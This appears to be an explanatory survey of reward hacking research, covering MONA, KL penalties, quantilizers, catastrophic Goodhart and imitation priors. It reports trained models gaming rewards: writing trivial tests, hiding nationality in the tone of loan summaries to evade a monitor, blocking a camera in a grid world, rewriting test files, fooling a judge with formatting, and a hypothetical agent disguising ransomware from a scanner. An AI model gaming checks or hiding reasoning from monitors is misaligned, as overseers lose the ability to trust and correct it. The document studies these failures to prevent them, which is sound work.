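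Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris by judging their actions. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, whereas a comparable algorithm that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Judging actions made early learning faster, but the trainers' understanding of Tetris limited how well the agents eventually played. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further, while other algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

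TAMER assumes that the feedback an action deserves does not depend on how the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by showing people a virtual dog taking a safe but roundabout route to its goal. People who had previously watched the dog walk through forbidden squares gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was −18.3 among people who had already seen the dog take the roundabout route, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best one. On average, people therefore praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior, and otherwise criticized it.

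An advantage changes in the same way, because it compares an action with the agent's current average return. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once the agent has learned to take the best one.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. In its basic form, each piece of feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

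Δθ = α · f · ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here α is the step size. The gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction that raises the action's probability fastest, so negative feedback lowers that probability. If the feedback equals the true advantage on average, these updates converge to a policy that no small change can improve. Trainers can't calculate advantages, so they have to judge the agent's usual behaviour by watching it.

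Feedback that matched the advantage would also remove Fido's loop. Once he reliably followed the path, correct steps would have an advantage of zero, and a lap would bring only the two scoldings. The trainers in the 2015 study reduced their praise as the dog improved but didn't stop praising it, so real feedback only roughly resembles an advantage.

On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that required combining skills. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then later rewarded it only once. The single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered the value it gave to staying still, and the robot drove off. One of the researchers did all the training,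 so the comparison doesn't show how well untrained users would do.

### Leaving foresight to the overseer

TAMER and COACH rely on the trainer's foresight mainly to make teaching easier. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", relies on an overseer's foresight to prevent reward hacking. Training considers only the reward for the agent's current step, but that reward includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea to approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of the one it expects to lead to the best outcome.

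MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps earn an undeserved reward together but neither would be enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write weak tests and then write bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first step because of the reward for the second. At step t, it favours the action a that maximises

r(sₜ, a) + E[ γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … ]

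where E is the average over what might happen next. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast:

rᴵ(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, which accounts for the action's expected future usefulness. Training for the current step does not use rewards from later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about control incentives. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the action is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, the states that follow, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the action's immediate effects and the current step's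 two rewards. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a future hack, even if it is able to, but it still gains from making its current action look good to the overseer.

MONA can also outperform imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the return an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. The agent then takes the action that would give the expert the best position to continue from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's policy in every situation, so it is optimal if the expert is. Both results concern the training reward, so they hold for the true reward only if the two rewards agree.

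MONA differs from process supervision, which also judges individual steps. Outcome supervision grades only the final result, such as the answer to a maths problem, while process supervision grades each line of the working. But standard training with process supervision still adds up the grades, so an early step can earn credit for a high score later. The agent then learns whatever process both looks good and produces a high final score.

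### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards for each step, to separate the effect of judging steps from the effect of short-sighted training. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in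 training but did much better on tests that the agents had not written. Both agents tried hacks during training, so MONA did not succeed just because it failed to find them.

The MONA agent was not rewarded for making the next step easier, so it had no incentive to write weak tests. This result depends on unusual prompts, which told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Farquhar and colleagues used them because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to show much improvement. They acknowledge that the prompts probably affected exploration and learning.

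In the second experiment, the agent first rewrote a synthetic loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. The agent received +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

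The ordinary agent exceeded this ceiling while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's position favourably and an English applicant's sceptically, then used that tone to decide. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced its score. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

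An accident suggests that the monitor did not drive the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's sign by accident, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model was already inclined to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment therefore shows that outcome rewards can produce hidden codes, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes them.

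The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the attempt when it detected a box entering the hole. The hack was to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first one too.

Because this world is small, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best policy for any planning horizon, meaning the number of steps whose rewards count. They took the approval from a policy that behaved as intended. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, and with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. When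 blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the horizon could also be longer before the agent hacked. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to guess low.

MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned. Farquhar and colleagues trained one neural network to always block the camera, then retrained it with MONA. It learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch. This supports their explanation that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering hacks.

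Another experiment used an auction game in which ordinary training was supposed to make two agents collude. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it under either ordinary training or MONA, so the game provides no evidence for or against MONA.

### Where the approval comes from

Basing approval on evidence of what an action leads to can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. After the agent wrote its summary, a separate model that was not being trained made the decision, and the resulting reward became the summary's approval. The hack returned, with the agent learning to write summaries whose tone pushed the separate model towards the rewarded decision. The agent was still trained on each summary's own approval alone, but that approval now depended on the outcome.

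The protection therefore depends on overseers approving actions because they seem likely to help, not because they turned out to work. In the most cautious version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to ask how useful the action seems if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this option will often be the right one. At the other extreme, overseers wait for the real outcome and base their approval on it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A team of experts or a prediction market could improve the forecasts, but might also reward a hack. Traders who noticed a hidden code in the loan summaries could correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why.

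Approval in these experiments came from a language model in the coding and loan tasks and from a calculation in the grid world, not from people. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied the grid world with a learned model giving the approval. Heath first checked the neural-network results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, but did not repeat the training. In those results, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval.

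Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hacking.

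### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Similarly, a chatbot could still earn approval by agreeing with its user. Many of the cheats found in commercial agents, such as reading answers from a testing system's files, might also count as single steps, and MONA would discourage them only if the overseer recognised them as cheating. Training could also still lead an agent to exploit a reward model's errors within a step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, which could mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

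The second drawback is that the agent can miss good strategies that nobody can foresee. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players and proved brilliant. An overseer forecasting its usefulness would probably have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. In Go, the reward is exactly right, so missing such a move would only make the agent worse. In a task with a flawed reward, a strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. The case for MONA is therefore strongest where people trust their forecasts more than their measurements of outcomes.

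Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then discover the rest. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained for the short term might still learn to plan and optimise internally. If a model acquired goals elsewhere in training, it might pursue a multi-step hack that MONA never rewarded.

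Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought the risks were still limited, and advised developers to watch more closely for hacks and correct them. They expect this approach to fail once agents can learn to evade the monitoring. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to compress the code unless the overseer thought compression was useful.

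## Does staying close to a human policy prevent exploitation?

MONA prevents some hacks by changing which rewards count towards each step, whereas a prior leaves the rewards unchanged and penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy. An agent that stays near behaviour people have already judged should find fewer errors to exploit, but the protection depends on how the penalty measures distance. The usual measure, the KL divergence, adds only a small penalty for rare actions with very high proxy rewards.

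### How the KL penalty changes a policy

For a single decision, the KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the proxy reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the price of each nat of divergence. A large β keeps the agent near the reference policy, and β = 0 leaves plain reward maximisation.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

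Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is best, solve its formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective makes π₀ cancel out:

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

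*GARDO* (2025), a method for training diffusion models, uses this result to explain reward hacking. Under π*, the odds of one output against another equal their odds under the reference policy times exp(reward gap/β). If the proxy reward for an output is too high, that output's odds rise exponentially with the error.

The formula for π* also has the form of Bayes' rule, in which an updated belief is proportional to a prior belief times the likelihood of the evidence. The reference policy acts as the prior belief about which outputs are good, and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued for this interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). On this view, β expresses how much the designers trust the reward, since a small β treats it as strong evidence. But a badly wrong reward can make a bad action likely even if the prior gave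 it one chance in ten thousand.

That is what happens in the three-action example, where C has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10:

| β | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 3.1 | 4.82 | −3.36 |

The reference policy already earns a true reward of 1.10, and training with a penalty strong enough to keep C rare improves on it very little. No value of β brings the true reward above 1.12. The same β applies to both the useful reward gap and the misleading one. At β = 1, B's 1-point lead over A multiplies its odds by 2.7, while C's 9-point lead multiplies its odds by about 8,100.

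### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a different compromise between imitation and optimisation in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

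Because the quantilizer discards at most a fraction 1 − q of the probability and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under the reference policy

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Disastrous actions that people hardly ever take are also rare under the quantilizer.

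In the three-action example, the top tenth of the reference policy's probability consists of exactly B and C. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes B with probability 0.999 and C with probability 0.001, so its average true reward is 1.99. Each action it keeps is 10 times as likely as before, so its divergence from the reference policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL-regularised policy with the same divergence (β ≈ 1.05) takes C about 31% of the time and has an average true reward of −2.29.

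These numbers were chosen to show the difference, and q = 0.1 is ideal for them. At q = 0.2 the quantilizer would choose A half the time, and at q = 0.0001 it would always choose C. But the reason for the gap is general. A KL limit constrains an average of logarithms, so a policy can use the whole limit on one action, which here makes C about 3,100 times as likely. A quantilizer limits the increase for each action separately.

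Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus an implicit reward, which covers whatever the designers left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k under people's demonstrations, the quantilizer's average true reward is guaranteed to be at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002, so the guaranteed minimum is 2.008 − 0.02 = 1.988, which is exactly what the quantilizer earns. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these conditions.

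The guarantee depends on the proxy erring only by overrating actions. If the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. The people's good results might then come from ordinary actions whose value the proxy misses, and a quantilizer could discard those actions.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human attempts. They outperformed reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but clearly beat ordinary imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including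 pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results support using human data over pure optimisation, but give little reason to prefer quantilizing to ordinary imitation.

Long tasks are also a problem. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of 10 steps at q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the human policy. Quantilizing over whole plans would avoid this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents an efficient algorithm for a related approach to multi-step decisions.

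Staying close to a human policy also limits what an agent can do. If one human plan in a million solves a problem, an agent needs q near one in a million to choose such a plan reliably, and the bound on harm grows a millionfold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimisation as an inefficient safeguard because it restricts planning and execution across the board. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trustworthy reference distribution would come from, and a model that imitates people may make mistakes that people never would.

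### When a few errors are enormous

When a KL-regularised agent raises an action's probability to p, its KL divergence from the reference policy π₀ increases by about p · ln(p/π₀(a)) nats. This increase depends only weakly on how rare the action is under the reference policy. If an action were a thousand times rarer, taking it 1% of the time would add only 0.07 nats more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens if ever rarer outputs can have ever larger errors in reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

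They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and otherwise it is light-tailed. Suppose an agent wants to raise its average proxy reward by at least 10 points by occasionally producing outputs whose error exceeds t. It needs to do so in a fraction 10/t of its attempts, at the following cost:

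| Error size t | Fraction of attempts | Cost if P(X > t) = 1/t² (heavy tail) | Cost if P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent can gain 10 points or 10 million while keeping its divergence from the reference policy as small as it likes, by looking for larger errors. With the light tail, looking for larger errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a divergence close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies earn no more true reward than the reference policy. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, and increasing β doesn't rule it out.

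A more encouraging theorem applies when the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without bound. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. The theorem also describes only the limit as the penalty weakens, so it doesn't show that any given β is safe. In the three-action example, rewards stop at 10, so there are no tails, yet the KL-regularised policy still does badly at β = 1.

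To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot replies roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. The researchers also searched for nonsense text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best such text 1% of the time would have diverged from the chatbot by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. So these two reward models don't seem open to catastrophic Goodhart. Other rewards might be, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

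### Proxies that only correlate with the goal

The independence assumption is hard to defend, and designers rarely know how the errors in their proxy rewards are distributed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. In its traffic example, a few automated cars help to smooth the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two go together when people drive normally. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and earning less true reward than the reference policy.

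Their main theorem bounds the damage, and a short argument is enough to derive it. Let u and v be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Split u into a part that follows v and an uncorrelated remainder w with the same mean and standard deviation:

u = r·v + √(1 − r²)·w, so r·E_π[v] = E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·E_π[w]

E_π[w] = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)·w] ≤ √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) )

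E_π means the average under policy π, and the inequality in the second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy. Combining the lines gives

E_π[v] ≥ ( E_π[u] − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(π ‖ π₀) ) ) / r

An agent that maximises the right-hand side is guaranteed to beat the reference policy whenever that side is above zero. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

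In the three-action example, r is 0.80 even though the proxy is badly wrong about C, because the reference policy very rarely takes C. The quantilizer and the KL-regularised policy at β ≈ 1.05 have the same KL divergence, but their χ² divergences are 9 and about 980. This is because χ² grows in proportion to how much likelier an action has become, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that increase. The bound guarantees the quantilizer a true reward of at least 1.54, well above the reference policy's 1.10, but guarantees the KL-regularised policy only about −2.7.

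For an agent that acts over many steps, π and π₀ in the bound stand for occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The usual KL penalty instead compares the two policies' action probabilities within each situation, and small differences in those probabilities can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee the true reward.

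The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot whose whole reply counts as one action, which may help explain why the usual one has worked tolerably in that setting. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings: traffic; glucose; pandemic policy, with a proxy that ignored political costs; a language model trained against a small reward model; and a grid world in which a robot could make its tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler. Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so they trained a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with each penalty at its best strength.

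| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |

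Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one, but only the occupancy penalty greatly improved glucose control. For the language model, the gap between χ² and KL is small compared with the variation between runs. The best strength for each penalty was chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not have, so these figures are optimistic for all the penalties.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same assumption further. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. For a given policy, the rescaled true reward in that worst case is

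r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[u]² )

The new term, E_π[u]², removes the part of the divergence that reflects a higher proxy reward. The tighter bound raises the quantilizer's guaranteed reward in the three-action example from 1.54 to 1.69.

In the same five settings, the new method achieved better worst-case rewards than the occupancy penalty and stayed competitive on the true reward. The occupancy penalty did worse partly because its second network had too little training to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, so the agent still reached situations that the reference policy never visits, where neither guarantee applies. Training that network more reduced the problem. The developer must still choose r, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to do so. They picked the value that gave the best worst-case reward, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but the true correlation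 could be lower.

### Why some developers dropped the penalty

The KL penalty was a standard part of training language models on human preferences, but its use now depends on the kind of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. The developers of Kimi kept it to stabilise training. The argument for dropping it is that it slows learning and keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a rule that compares answers with a known solution is harder to exploit than a reward model.

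Recent experiments confirm the tradeoff in the three-action example, where a penalty that limits exploitation also limits improvement. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty kept a model's writing closer to human text but limited its gains in reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had discovered how to exploit its grader did so in 49.8% of cases without a penalty. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this exploitation, but mostly by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

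KL penalties remain common where the reward comes from a learned model. *IR³* (2026), a method meant to remove reward hacking from models after training, maximises a cleaned-up reward and uses a KL penalty to keep the corrected model close to the original.

Ackermann and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, illustrate why the kind of reward matters. They trained two small models, using either a rule or another language model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

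| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When the judge supplied it, the larger model ended up solving almost nothing without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. It would therefore be unwise to drop the penalty when training with a judge just because it doesn't help with checkable answers.

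### Moving the reference policy, or doing without it

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the agent's current policy at regular intervals. This ought to weaken the prior. Each round multiplies an action's probability by exp(r/β), so the ideal policy after i rounds is the same as under a single penalty of β/i. In the three-action example, four rounds at β = 4 would end at the β = 1 policy, which has a true reward of −3.36.

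Yet resets did better than any fixed penalty when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The trained model's summaries beat a reference summary 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. Two of the three other models also improved, and the third stayed about the same (82.5% and 82.0%).

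Their explanation is that some high proxy rewards are sharp peaks, where a slight change in the policy's parameters makes the reward drop steeply, and that such peaks are more likely to be errors in the reward model than real improvements. If training continues for a while after the reward levels off, the policy tends to settle in a flatter region, and the next round starts from there. In one run, the steepness and the reward model's error fell together in each round, as this explanation predicts.

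Gradient regularisation seeks flat regions directly and needs no reference policy. It maximises

E_π[r] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate how to reduce the gradient, the algorithm computes it, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction and computes it again. This more than doubled the time for each update, from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost was small.

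The method gave the best results in every column of the GSM8K table. It also did best at following general instructions. With it, a 3-billion-parameter model's replies beat the reference replies in 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 49.2% with resets. The same language model supplied the preference labels and judged these replies, so these win rates measure success by that model's standard.

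Gradient regularisation uses no human data beyond the reward, so it replaces the human prior instead of improving it. Its theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits text well. The method also can't detect a reward error that is broad and flat. A reward model that slightly overrates every long answer could produce such an error, and the method might then steer the policy towards it. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but warn that a low gradient could be misleading in such a case.

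### Hacks already in the starting model

All these distance penalties rely on the assumption that the reference policy rarely hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily that assumption can fail. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its answer and the file that tests it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

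The fine-tuning data came from about 16,000 worked solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, filtered to keep those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the solutions kept were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer. Fine-tuning on these solutions left other models with a hacking rate near zero, but reinforcement learning then brought the hacks back. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone, hacked in 96.3% of cases in the final evaluation. It always hacked by overriding the test, as in the demonstrations.

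Some models did not follow this pattern. Two of the eight learned to hack without fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked even after it. Models that learned to hack could also do so on other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% in the original model to 38%.

Khalifa and colleagues did not vary a KL penalty, but the formula for π* suggests why one might not help. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and its reference policy hacks in 1.2% of attempts and fails in the rest. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.2, the best KL-regularised policy hacks 64% of the time. If the reference policy hacked only once in a million attempts, the best policy would hack about 0.015% of the time. On problems the model can solve, hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, so the penalty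 preserves the reference policy's ratio between them.

Cleaning the demonstrations worked better than most attempts to correct the model later. In this task, a program can check every demonstration exactly. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any version they tried. Strict instructions not to tamper with the test also suppressed hacking, but the true reward fell to zero.

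*Right in the Right Way* used the same task with even worse demonstrations, 10% of them hacks. It trained a model on both the test result and a reward for behaving like the demonstrations, which was learned from them. The model hacked very little and solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the true reward. The demonstrations served in the critic role here, and the result depended on most of them being honest.

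## How far can an imitation of people be trusted as the policy to stay near?

Even if every demonstration is honest, the reference policy is a network trained to predict the demonstrator. It gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, and a KL penalty measures the agent's distance from the network, not from the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a capable agent can exploit the difference between the two, and that training the network on more data helps very slowly.

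### Near the imitation, far from the person

Let τ be the trusted person's policy, π₀ the imitation and π the agent's policy. Training the imitation makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small by penalising π₀ for giving a low probability to anything the person did. The agent's penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small. Designers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but keeping the other two small doesn't guarantee this.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a programmer never deletes a failing test, the imitation deletes it with probability 0.005, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitation. Then

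KL(τ ‖ π₀) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0

KL(π ‖ τ) = ∞

The last divergence is infinite if the imitation ever deletes the test, however rarely. The agent can also delete the test more often than the imitation does. If the imitation deletes it with probability 0.005, an agent that deletes it every time is only ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats, away from the imitation.

An imitation acting alone would make this mistake once in 200 attempts, which may be tolerable. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for whichever of the imitation's mistakes earn the most reward. The KL penalty doesn't remove those mistakes, because the best KL-regularised policy gives bad outputs some probability whenever the reference policy does (*Reducing the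 Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025).

Quantilizers have the same problem, because their bound on harm is relative to the policy they sample from. Suppose people never take action C in the three-action example, but the imitation wrongly gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. The 0.1-quantilizer would still take C once in a thousand attempts.

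Such errors are hard to remove by watching people for longer. Suppose a predictor starts with every possible rate of test deletion equally likely. After a programmer has passed up n chances to delete a test, it gives the next deletion a probability of 1/(n + 2). After a thousand chances, an agent that made deletion certain would diverge from the predictor by 6.9 nats. After a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats, so a thousand times more data only doubles it.

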